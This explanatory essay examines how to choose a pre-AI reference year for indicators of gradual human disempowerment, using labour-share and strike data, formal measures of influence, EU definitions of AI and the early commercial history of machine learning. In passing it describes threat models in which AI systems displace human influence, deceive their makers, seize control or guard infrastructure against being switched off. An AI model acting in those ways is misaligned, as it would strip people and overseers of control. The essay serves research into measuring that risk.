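# Choosing a pre-AI reference year for measuring human influence

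## What disempowerment indicators measure and why they need a reference year

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, with no sudden takeover. Human influence is people's power to affect outcomes, from the terms of their own jobs to the policy of a state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) set out the argument under that name. By October 2026 the general press had covered it, in articles such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

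To tell whether people are losing influence to AI, we have to compare the present with an earlier date, ideally one before AI had taken over anything important. Such a date is hard to find because AI reached different parts of life at different times. Bureaucracies, markets, statistical scoring and rule-based software (programs that follow hand-written rules rather than learning from data) had also taken decisions away from individuals long before AI did. The plausible choices are 2012, 2019 and late 2022, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

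### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could lead to catastrophe without the causes found in most accounts, which are people misusing AI or an AI system deceiving its makers and seizing control. They start from the disputed claim that economies, cultures and states are fairly aligned with people, meaning that these systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last. Kulveit and colleagues argue that two things keep the systems serving people. People influence them explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to care whether wage earners are healthy, educated and reasonably content, whoever wins the election. This dependence is easy to overlook because every known society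 has had it.

That dependence weakens if AI does jobs better or more cheaply, because competition pushes firms and ministries to use it. Both ways people steer these systems then lose force: a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say, and a person without wages can buy little. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than human staff did. The damage also spreads between systems, since companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be permanent and could end in human extinction.

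All of this can happen without anyone noticing a loss at the time. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders. The firm does well, and its competitors copy it. The loss becomes clear only much later, when a company board tries to overrule its AI advisers and the share price collapses.

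It is still unclear how likely this is. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume unhindered technical progress, when in reality society affects how technology develops. The disagreement is partly about measurable facts. If the objection is right, good measures of human influence should stay steady even as AI improves.

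### The proposed indicators

An indicator is a repeatedly measured number that stands for human influence in some area. Kulveit and colleagues propose several for each of their three systems. For the economy, they suggest labour's share of GDP, the fraction of corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy industries and those that still rely on people. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, how common and deep relationships between people and AI are, and changes in how culture passes between people. Their political indicators are the complexity of legislation (a rough guide to whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and propaganda, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still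 influence outcomes.

Some of these indicators need a reference year more than others. The proportion of popular content that comes from AI was close to zero in every year before AI could produce such content, so any of those years would serve about equally well, once people agree on what counts as AI. Labour's share of GDP, the complexity of laws and the working of democracy were all changing long before AI, and they will keep changing for reasons unrelated to it. A current value for one of these indicators means little without an earlier value to compare it with.

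Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in section 6.2 of their paper that many of the systems in question have no external reference points for judging how well they serve people. There is no perfectly aligned economy, for example, to compare a real one with. Researchers can therefore only compare a system with its own past, which shows how much it has changed but not how good it was to begin with.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking this erosion. They take a mathematical approach and propose three metrics based on decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. The metrics measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest effective ones are, and who is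 in them.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can carry a vote. If AI systems replace two members, one human can carry a vote with no other human's support. If they replace three, the AI systems can outvote the humans every time. The number of votes needed stays the same throughout, so only the third metric, the make-up of the coalitions, shows the loss of human influence.

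The model also has a definite end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, so an analyst can measure distance from it. Most indicators don't offer this. But using the method requires knowing who can decide which questions. A committee's rules specify this, but it is hard to see who could list it for a national culture. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the make-up of coalitions over time, so their metrics also need an initial measurement for comparison.

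### What the choice of year changes

The reference year is the past date whose value later values of an indicator are compared with. The baseline is the value, or more loosely the state of affairs, at that date. Climate science uses the words in much the same way: in its glossary the IPCC (2014), the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a baseline as the state against which change is measured. The calculation is a subtraction:

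change = value now − value in the reference year

The choice of reference year determines the size of any decline. Labour's share, for example, is defined by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (the US government's labour statistics agency) as the percentage of output that goes to workers as compensation. In the American nonfarm business sector it was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site. It was 65% in the early 1950s, so it has fallen about 11 percentage points since then. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page of the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, gives the same series as an index with 2017 set to 100. The index value for that quarter, 95.5, implies a fall of only about two and a half percentage points since 2017. Both figures are correct, but most of the larger fall happened before anyone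 could have blamed AI, and 2017 is a statistical convention unrelated to AI.

When an indicator rises and falls over time, the choice of reference year can also determine whether it shows an increase or a decrease. Strikes are a useful example. They are not on Kulveit and colleagues' list, but they bear directly on the argument because a strike only works if the employer needs the workers. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, publishes the number of US workers involved in major work stoppages, which are those with at least 1,000 workers. The number for 2025 was 306,800, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 major work stoppages began in 2025 and idled 306,800 workers* (2026) confirms.

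| Reference year | Workers in major stoppages that year | 2025 value minus that year's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 148,100 | +158,700 |
| 2019 | 425,500 | −118,700 |
| 2022 | 120,600 | +186,200 |

American workers are using their power to strike far more than in 2012 or 2022, but over a quarter less than in 2019. The choice of reference year will determine whether influence appears to have risen or fallen for any indicator whose fluctuations are larger than its long-term change.

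An indicator's level may not matter. Boudreaux, in an interview published as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), says we should watch the trajectory: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has become. Changing the reference year moves every reading up or down by the same amount and leaves the shape of the curve alone. Someone who only wants to know whether overrides have risen or fallen since last year does not need a pre-AI reference year. They also could not use one, because before AI there were no AI recommendations to override.

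But most people want to know whether a trend changed when AI arrived, which still requires a reference year. The index of labour's share fell by 4.4 points between 2017 and the end of 2025, then by another 1.9 points in the first three quarters of 2026. This looks like an acceleration, but to tell whether it is one, and whether AI has anything to do with it, we need to know how the index was moving before AI could affect it.

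### Three candidate years and four tests

In 2012, a deep learning system, which learns from examples through many layers of simple computing units, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI. In 2019, the last year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the company OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the general public began to use such models.

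Climate scientists have also had to choose a reference period. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to limit warming above "pre-industrial" levels but doesn't define the period. In *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature since the Preindustrial Period*, Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues (2017) looked for a period before human activity had much effect on the climate, with widespread observations and with natural influences, such as volcanoes and the sun, close to present levels. They found no perfect period and chose 1720–1800 as the best compromise. Their criteria of timing, measurement and normality also apply to human influence. Human influence needs a fourth test, of meaning, because an indicator such as a strike count only stands in for influence, whereas temperature is the quantity climate scientists want to know.

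The reference year must come before AI began to affect the area being measured. For example, machine-learning systems were ranking social media feeds years before ChatGPT, so an indicator of who decides what people read online would treat their influence as normal if its baseline were late 2022. The usual climate baseline of 1850–1900 has a milder form of the same problem, since greenhouse gases had been rising for about a century by 1850.

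The measurement test requires data from the reference year itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations between people and AI chatbots, could have no counterpart for 2012, when there were no comparable conversations to study. This test tends to conflict with timing, because an earlier year is safer from AI's effects but usually has worse data. Similarly, 1720–1800 is a cleaner pre-industrial climate baseline than 1850–1900 but has very few thermometer records.

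A year can also pass on both counts and still be unusual. In Climate Lab Book's *Defining ‘pre-industrial’*, Hawkins rules out the early 1800s because several large volcanic eruptions had cooled the planet. The pandemic made 2020 an obviously unusual year for strikes, with only 27,000 American workers involved in major stoppages. Less obviously, 2019 was unusual too. That year 425,500 workers were involved, 270,000 of them in educational services, compared with an annual average of 147,660 for 2010–2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2019* (2020). The figure for 2012 was within 500 of that average. Each indicator therefore needs its own check, because a year that looks ordinary for the economy as a whole may be a poor reference year for that indicator.

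Meaning is the hardest test to pass, because people have to be able to interpret the level in the reference year. The count of 120,600 workers in stoppages in 2022 shows how a number can fail. A low count might mean that workers were too weak to strike, or that employers were giving them what they wanted without a strike, and the count alone cannot distinguish these opposite states of human influence. Better data would help with this example but would not remove the whole difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and acknowledges that assessing it involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent.

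## Deciding whose influence to measure, and over what

People use "human influence" to mean a group's influence over others, the number of decisions that humans make, or a person's say over their own life. When a union wins a strike, its members gain influence over their employer, but humans make the same number of decisions as before, and a member may have no more say over her own working day. The three can also move in opposite directions, and each was high at a different time, so anyone building an indicator has to choose between them before choosing a reference year.

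### Individual control, relative influence and human share

Individual control is how much a person can decide about their own life and work. It falls when someone can no longer set her own hours or do her job the way she thinks best. Past levels of individual control look high or low depending on whose control we measure. An English handloom weaver in 1780 worked at his own pace, unlike the factory workers who came after him, but his wife could own almost nothing in her own name.

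Relative influence is how much ordinary people affect collective outcomes compared with elites and organisations. It falls when a vote, petition or strike affects policy less than it used to, or when lobbying affects it more. Ordinary people's relative influence looks low in years before most adults could vote. In the United States it looks high in the 1950s because about a third of workers belonged to unions, though many black Southerners still could not vote.

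Human share is the part of a society's work and decisions that humans do or make, whoever those humans are. It falls when a machine takes over a task or a decision from a person. Machines have been taking over physical work for centuries, but humans made practically every decision until computers arrived, so the human share of decisions looks close to 100% in any earlier year. This includes years when a king made most of the important decisions. A high human share therefore doesn't mean that most people had any influence.

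*Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly distinguishes between individuals losing agency, power concentrating among a few actors, and human influence in general declining. It also describes a kind of disempowerment that none of the three quantities captures well. Countries in an arms race can reach a situation that none of them wanted, even though humans make every decision and no country has gained an advantage.

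### A benefits office with invented numbers

Suppose a council's benefits office decides 1,000 claims a year. At first its clerks use their own judgement. Then the council adopts a public rulebook, which the clerks must follow. Later, software applies the same rulebook and passes only unusual cases to staff. Finally, the council lets the software's supplier revise the rules without consulting anyone. Real agencies have taken similar steps, but the numbers here are made up.

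| Stage | Individual control: claims where the claimant's explanation could change the decision | Relative influence: changes to who qualifies, out of 10 a year, that residents pushed for | Human share: claims that a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks with discretion | 300 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Clerks bound by rules | 30 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Software applying the same rules | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| Software with the supplier's rules | 20 | 1 | 50 |

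Most individual control disappears when the rulebook is introduced, because a clerk who believes a claimant's story can no longer act on it. The clerks also lose control over their own work then. The human share stays the same under the rulebook, since a person still decides every claim, and collapses only when the software comes in. Relative influence rises with the rulebook, because residents can now read the rules and press the council to change them, and falls when the supplier takes over.

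The right reference period therefore depends on the quantity being measured. For individual control it is the period of discretion, and for human share it is any time before the software. For relative influence, the best reference year could even be one when the software was already running. An analyst who used the rulebook period as the baseline would find the whole fall in human share, but only 10 of the 280 claims over which individuals lost control. Control over the other 270 had already been lost by then, so that loss would be built into the baseline.

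Not all of the 300 claims had good outcomes, since a clerk with discretion can also refuse someone he dislikes. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* argues that standard procedures reduce the room for human judgement but can limit how badly any one person fares. Some claimants would have preferred the rulebook, but an indicator of individual control would still record its introduction as a loss.

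### A test of collective control

People also have influence as a group. In a LessWrong discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter complained that "disempowerment" implies losing control we have now, but that nobody says what that control is. The commenter in effect suggested testing for collective influence by asking whether an outcome would follow if enough people wanted it. "Enough" could mean everyone, a supermajority such as two-thirds, or a bare majority.

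The commenter's example was forcing a company to turn off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model. A majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot reliably do this, because laws and procedures protect the company. The commenter thought that even a supermajority probably couldn't, and certainly not quickly. If so, people lacked this kind of control before AI had any effect on it.

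The reply was that supermajorities can usually get their way on matters they care a lot about. If a supermajority of the US Congress wants something, and its members know that their voters want it too, they can probably pass a law. The president would probably agree, and if not, two-thirds of both houses can override a veto. The objection was that voters and politicians often want different things, partly because power is so unequal. The defender of supermajorities accepted that a large group of people without power could fail to get its way, but saw this far more as a matter of how humans share power among themselves than of humans collectively losing it.

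The two sides are talking about different quantities. Whether a supermajority of ordinary citizens gets its way is a question of relative influence. Unanimity depends much more on human share. If literally everyone wanted the data centre off, its technicians would want it off too, and they would switch it off. This works only while people run the place. If AI systems operate and guard the building, everyone agreeing may not be enough. A data centre in 2012, 2019 or 2022 would have passed the unanimity test, so any of the three years would do as a baseline for it. (An arms race might have failed it in all of them, because every country can want to stop while none dares to stop first.)

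A "no" to the majority version in the reference year is partly what people chose, because constitutions deliberately stop majorities from doing certain things, so only a change in the answer would be informative. The supermajority version is probably the most useful for an indicator, because delay is measurable. An analyst could list proposals that two-thirds of the public supported in polls in a given year and count how many became law within five years. Polls exist for all three candidate years, but they cannot measure how far the media, or later AI, had shaped what people wanted.

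### Empowerment and POWER

Researchers who study robots and learning programs have tried to define influence mathematically. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, restate as the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to what he or she later perceives:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

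A is the action and S′ is the later state. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference, I, is how much we learn about the later state from the action, in bits. We take the maximum over every way of choosing actions, p(a), because empowerment measures what a person could do, rather than what she does. When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results she can reach.

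Suppose a jobseeker can apply for job A or job B through an agency. If she always gets the job she applies for, her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the agency puts her in job A whatever she does, it is 0. If the agency gives her the other job one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits. Empowerment doesn't count influence that she cannot perceive.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. Their measure, which they write POWER, is the average of how well someone could do from her present position across a range of goals she might have:

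POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the present state, and R is a goal that assigns a value to each state. V*(s) is the highest total value she could collect from s onwards, with later values discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over possible goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because she has no choice about already being in s, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

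Suppose each job's value to the jobseeker is a random number between 0 and 1, and she can stay in whichever job she picks. With one job available, she gets ½ on average. With two, she takes the better one, which is worth ⅔ on average.

| Jobs she can choose from | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |

Both measures rise with the number of options, which is sensible, but the empowerment formula does not account for what the person wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using the example of a person with four possible goals and three moves. One AI assistant gives her a board of seven switches unrelated to any of her goals, while another lets her reach whichever goal she has. Her empowerment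 is 9 bits with the first assistant and about 3.7 bits with the second.

POWER includes goals, but somebody has to choose them. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is reaching a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER. The formula also assumes that people always make the best possible choice. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but Turner and colleagues admit that it seems wrong to say a ticket buyer has the power to win.

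Researchers have computed these measures for mazes and other small artificial worlds, but nobody seems to have computed either for a society. The definitions require a list of the states the world could be in, the actions open to each person, and the probability that each action leads to each state, and no one could write that list for a country. Even in a maze, the number of possible action sequences grows quickly. In the one that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent has five options at each step, so five steps give 3,125 sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the underlying quantity "notoriously expensive to compute".

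Anyone measuring influence would also have to decide which things to measure it over. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the world the agent wants to control. For a citizen, these might be her income, her health or her country's laws, and each would give a different number.

Measuring a population's influence also requires a rule for adding up individuals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that the total should rise when power passes from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, and should stay the same when an all-powerful person joins the population. These rules are reasonable, but they add relative influence to a measure of individual control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) used an earlier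 total of this kind to guide an AI system in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares.

Influence is easier to measure over a single service. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a minimum for what they call goal revelation, meaning how much an observer could learn about a user's goal from what happened. The calculation uses two figures that a service's logs can supply: how often users get what they were after, and how often they would have got it by chance. Goal revelation can be high even when users fail. If someone rewired a two-button device so that each button did the other's job, an observer could still tell which result the user wanted, although the user would never get it. An analyst would therefore need to check the success rate too. The logs must also show what each user wanted. A benefits office might have such records from before AI, because claimants state on the form what they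 are asking for, but most activities leave none.

### Control by humanity as a whole

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, look for a definition that would work for one person, a company or the whole species. They define being in control as setting goals that are attainable but not bound to happen anyway, and achieving them reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun would rise whether or not we wanted it to. Control is also relative to who has it and at what level. The council in the invented example might be fully in control of its benefits budget while a claimant has no control over her own case.

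The definition fits humanity awkwardly. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions. Humanity comes closest to setting goals deliberately in agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the United Nations' development goals. An analyst could count how many such goals countries set and meet, but the lists for 2012 and 2019 would differ because the Sustainable Development Goals replaced the Millennium Development Goals, which expired in 2015. A missed target might also mean only that governments never took it seriously.

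Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it. If they are right, there was no control in 2012 to compare with. Chin and colleagues answer that people who shape conditions and incentives, and reliably get the results they want, are in control in an imperfect but meaningful sense. That seems right for a central bank or a school, but it is less clear for humanity because it is hard to say who would be doing the shaping.

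Their more useful point for measurement is that people can lose control without AI gaining any. One of their examples is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. The judges still decide every case, so the human share of verdicts stays at 100% while verdicts become less reliable. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), draws on a distinction between power over others and power to do something. The fake evidence gives no AI system power over the judges, but it reduces their power to find out what happened. An indicator that counts only the decisions AI has taken over would miss this loss.

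### Using AI without losing influence

Using AI does not always reduce human influence. Many proposed indicators, such as the proportion of popular content that comes from AI, measure how much people use it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, objects that such figures do not distinguish uses that reduce people's influence from uses that increase it. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers may simply be getting more done. One reader compared AI with musical instruments, since someone with a piano can compose things she could never work out with her voice alone.

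One test of control is whether people can still get the particular result they had in mind. In the post's example, an artist has control if she can realise her own vision of a piece. Prompting an AI system is often closer to choosing among the things it produces. Counting AI-generated pictures can't distinguish these two cases, so the post suggests also interviewing the people who use AI in each field.

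Another way is to ask whether people could take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation is not permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective rights to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Chin and colleagues describe the case of Klarna, a payments company that said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and had handled 2.3 million conversations in the first month. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring staff. The human share of Klarna's customer service had dropped sharply, but Klarna could still reverse the decision. Meanwhile, customers with unusual problems had lost some individual control.

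Adoption figures can also understate the loss, because a person who approves whatever the AI suggests still counts as a human decision-maker. Chin and colleagues describe a 2026 Starbucks promotion in South Korea whose slogan, reportedly written by an AI tool, seemed to mock the victims of a 1980 massacre. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The slogan itself was reportedly added later, without anyone submitting it for approval. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing reviewers by sending them cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. A reader replied that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect. They would not reveal, for example, that staff notice errors but keep quiet for fear of liability.

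The objection to adoption figures is strongest for individual control, which some uses of AI clearly increase. It is much weaker for human share, because the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on institutions no longer needing people, which can happen even if every user is happy with AI. A programmer who hands all her coding to AI may have more control over what she builds, but her employer may also need fewer programmers and so have less reason to listen to the ones who remain. Interviews with programmers would show the added control but could miss the fall in employment, which would appear in payroll records.

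## Deciding what counts as AI and when it began to matter

Which years count as "pre-AI" depends on how AI is defined. The pre-AI period ended in the 1950s if payroll programs count, since companies first ran their payrolls on computers then, but in late 2022 if only chatbots count. Official definitions fall between these extremes but still allow dates decades apart. Several kinds of machine learning were in everyday commercial use well before 2012.

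### What the official definitions include

Governments have largely settled on one definition of AI. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, explains the version its members approved in November 2023, and the EU AI Act's *Article 3* uses nearly the same one. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, recommendations, predictions or new content.

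Most of these conditions exclude very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (first published in February 2025) count a program as autonomous enough if it can produce an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Adapting after release is optional. Whether a program counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on what "infer" means, and neither the OECD's definition nor Article 3(1) names a technique that qualifies. On a plain reading, both include logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns several facts about a case into a probability.

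The Act names techniques in *Recital 12* (on the European Commission's website), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. It treats programs as inferring if they learn from data or reason from knowledge that people have encoded, but not if they only carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons". Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, fit both descriptions. They reason from encoded knowledge, but that knowledge consists of if-then rules that come solely from people, gathered by programmers from specialists such as doctors.

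The European Commission counts expert systems as AI and gives early programs for medical diagnosis as an example. An expert system combines its rules to reach a conclusion about a new patient, whereas a database search for everyone who bought a product last month only follows a fixed instruction. Later in the same document, however, the Commission refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". It also lists search methods among AI techniques, but excludes chess programs that search through possible moves and score the positions with a hand-made formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, worked largely this way.

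It is also unclear whether the Commission counts regression as AI. The Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression", but this may not exclude regression itself. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary in Data Protection Report, says that regression could fall outside the definition but finds no obvious logic behind the examples as a whole. One of the Commission's examples of AI is a spam filter that learns from labelled emails, which a programmer can build with logistic regression.

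| Definition | Expert systems | Logistic regression | Hand-written rules | "Pre-AI" ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and Article 3(1), read alone | Included | Included | Unclear | 1960s |
| Recital 12 | Included | Probably included | Excluded | 1960s |
| Commission guidelines | Included | Probably excluded | Excluded | About 1980 |
| Machine learning only, without regression | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | About 1990 |

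The last column gives roughly when businesses began to use the oldest technique that clearly qualifies. Lenders were scoring applicants with statistical formulas by the 1960s, and companies had expert systems by about 1980. The bottom row gives an unofficial definition that is probably closest to what most people now mean by AI, apart from those who mean only chatbots.

One of the Commission's criteria treats many years of settled use as a sign that a technique is only basic data processing, which would be awkward for a long-running indicator. Techniques could stop being AI as they age, and the "pre-AI" period would get longer although nothing in the past had changed. So far, the Commission still lists fraud detection as AI after more than thirty years of use. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* describes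 them as designed to evolve. Anyone building an indicator should write down one definition at the start and apply it to every year, including past years.

Lawmakers wrote these definitions to decide which products to regulate, not to measure influence. In the invented benefits office, software took over 950 of 1,000 decisions by applying a rulebook that people had written. Under Recital 12 that software is probably not AI, so a count of decisions lost to AI would stay at zero while the human share fell by 95%. If the council had put the same rulebook into an expert system, the whole fall would count as caused by AI, though claimants would have noticed no difference. Whether the software is classed as AI changes how much of the loss we attribute to AI, but not how much influence people lose.

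### Machine learning at work before 2012

Even under a fixed definition of AI, a technique has more than one possible start date. Researchers invent it, somebody sells a product that uses it, and large numbers of people come to depend on it, sometimes decades later. An onset date marks when AI began to matter in an area, so it should be close to the start of mass use.

In card payments the gap was short. Horan, who ran the fraud business at the analytics company FICO, recalls in *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (2014) that shop clerks used to telephone for permission to accept a credit card. Horan dates the modern period to 1992, when HNC Software launched Falcon, a program that kept a running summary of each cardholder's spending. From 1993, by Horan's timeline, Falcon also used neural networks, the forerunners of today's deep learning systems. Researchers had popularised the usual way of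 training them only in 1986. Falcon scored how likely each new purchase was to be fraudulent, and according to HNC Software's *Form 10-K/A-1* (1998), its annual report for 1997, a bank could withhold authorisation before the purchase went through.

Falcon was in mass use within a decade. American Banker's *HNC Updates Falcon Card Fraud System*, a trade-press item from shortly before 2000, reports that its users included 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers and most of the top 50 in the United States. In Fair Isaac's *HNC Software Webcast* (2002), HNC's management said it covered over 400 million cards. Fair Isaac, now FICO, bought HNC that year. Finextra's *Fair Isaac releases Falcon One fraud detection product* reports that when Fair Isaac launched another product in 2005, it claimed its fraud technology protected two-thirds of the world's credit cards.

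These figures all come from the seller, directly or through the trade press, and the seller's dates don't quite agree. Inman News' *Fair Isaac launches fraud detection system* (2005) describes the technology as 15 years old, which would put its start at 1990. But even if the true coverage was only half of what the company claimed, neural networks would still have been checking a third of the world's credit cards seven years before 2012.

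Cardholders benefited from this. Horan reports that card fraud in the US fell from about 0.18% of card payments in 1992 to about 0.05% in 2014, though an outsider might give Falcon and its successors less of the credit than he does. Banks also began to make some decisions about customers without a person involved at the time. HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (2000) describes a second product, ProfitMax, which helped banks decide whether to authorise a purchase by estimating how profitable the customer's account would be.

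Cheque reading followed a few years later. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a neural-network system, already on the market, that read millions of cheques a month. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) later reported several million a day. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall that by the late 1990s the system was reading over 10% of all cheques in the United States. This is one of the few figures from the period for AI's share of a whole national activity, although LeCun and Bengio had helped to build the system. It mostly did work that clerks would otherwise have done by typing in amounts, so the human share of the work fell. Customers kept as much control as before, because they had already decided how much to pay and whom.

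People used to decide for themselves which of their messages to look at, and spam filters took over that decision. Filters that learn from labelled messages spread in the early 2000s. One early filter learned from messages that 20 users had sorted by hand, and Hotmail later asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label messages. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, engineers at Google, call spam filtering a success story for machine learning and note that users rarely feel the need to check their spam folder. This is good evidence that the filters are accurate, but it also means that almost nobody reviews their decisions, although anyone can.

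Search engines began using machine learning to rank results at about the same time. Microsoft's *RankNet* says the company's researchers and search team started work on this in 2004. *MSN Search and Learning to Rank* (Linden, 2005) reports the company's switch to a neural network in June 2005. Linden found the neural network surprising but described machine learning as already common in search ranking. By September 2012, Microsoft's search engine, renamed Bing, was training its ranking models on thousands of features (Bing, 2012). Microsoft had a small share of searches, so these dates are better evidence of first commercial use than of mass use.

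By early 2000, HNC Software was offering online shops Offer Targeting, a neural-network product that used a shopper's interests and past purchases to suggest other things to buy. HNC listed Amazon and eBay among its new online customers, but did not state which of its products they had bought or how many shoppers saw the suggestions.

### Onset dates by area

The dates for social media, writing and software are much later. Facebook replaced the fairly simple, hand-weighted formula for its news feed with machine learning around 2011, and the company passed a billion users in 2012. Mass use followed first use almost immediately, because a company that runs a feed can switch everyone over at once. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a text-writing model, in 2020. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot was previewed in 2021 and went on general sale in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.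 Microsoft added an AI assistant to its Office programs for business customers in 2023.

| Area | First commercial use | Wide use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 1992 | Late 1990s | Horan; American Banker |
| Retail recommendation | By early 2000 | No usage figures | HNC Software |
| News feeds | About 2011 | About 2012 | Facebook's change of method and its user numbers |
| Writing | 2020 | From late 2022 | Releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT |
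| Software | 2021 | From 2022 | Preview and general release of GitHub Copilot |
| Office work | 1990s, for single tasks | From 2023 | LeCun and colleagues on cheques; release of Microsoft's assistant |

The dates for wide use range from the late 1990s to 2023, and some are better supported than others. The payments date is based on usage figures, though only the seller's. The dates for writing, software and office work are based on product releases because usage figures are lacking. Companies can take years to change how they work after a product appears, so wide use in those areas may have begun later than the table suggests. The office-work row also combines very different jobs, and a bank's cheque department, for example, would have a separate date.

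Where good usage data exist, a usage threshold would be better than a release date. An analyst could define onset as the first year in which AI handles a tenth of the decisions or tasks in an area. For American cheque reading, that would be in the late 1990s. A tenth is arbitrary, so the analyst should choose the threshold before seeing which reference years it allows.

### Whether only general-purpose systems matter

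Someone who prefers a late reference year could reply that the early systems don't count, because each did one narrow job, such as detecting fraud (Falcon) or reading cheques. A clerk who no longer had to type in amounts could do other work that the bank still needed a person for. This argument fits the theory of gradual disempowerment well, because a machine that does one task leaves institutions almost as dependent on people as before. A system that can also do the displaced clerk's next job is a much bigger threat.

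If AI means general-purpose AI, Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act has a suitable definition. It describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. How well a model must perform to count as competent is debatable. In 2019, GPT-2 could continue almost any text, but its output soon became incoherent. A year later, GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions after seeing a few examples, though it often made mistakes. By late 2022, ChatGPT was good enough at such tasks for the general public to use it. The first general-purpose system therefore dates from between 2020 and 2022 on most readings, or from 2019 on a generous one.

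The reply succeeds for writing and office work. Narrow tools have long existed in these areas. By 2000 HNC Software was selling SelectResponse, a program that answered customers' emails automatically from existing documents, and Gmail has offered to complete people's sentences since 2018. If every such tool counted as AI, no year after the 1990s would be pre-AI for office work. But a program that sends stock answers to common questions leaves nearly all of the writing to people, and employers still need them. Counting only general-purpose systems moves the date to 2020 or later, which fits the indicator's purpose. The same argument gives a similar date for software development.

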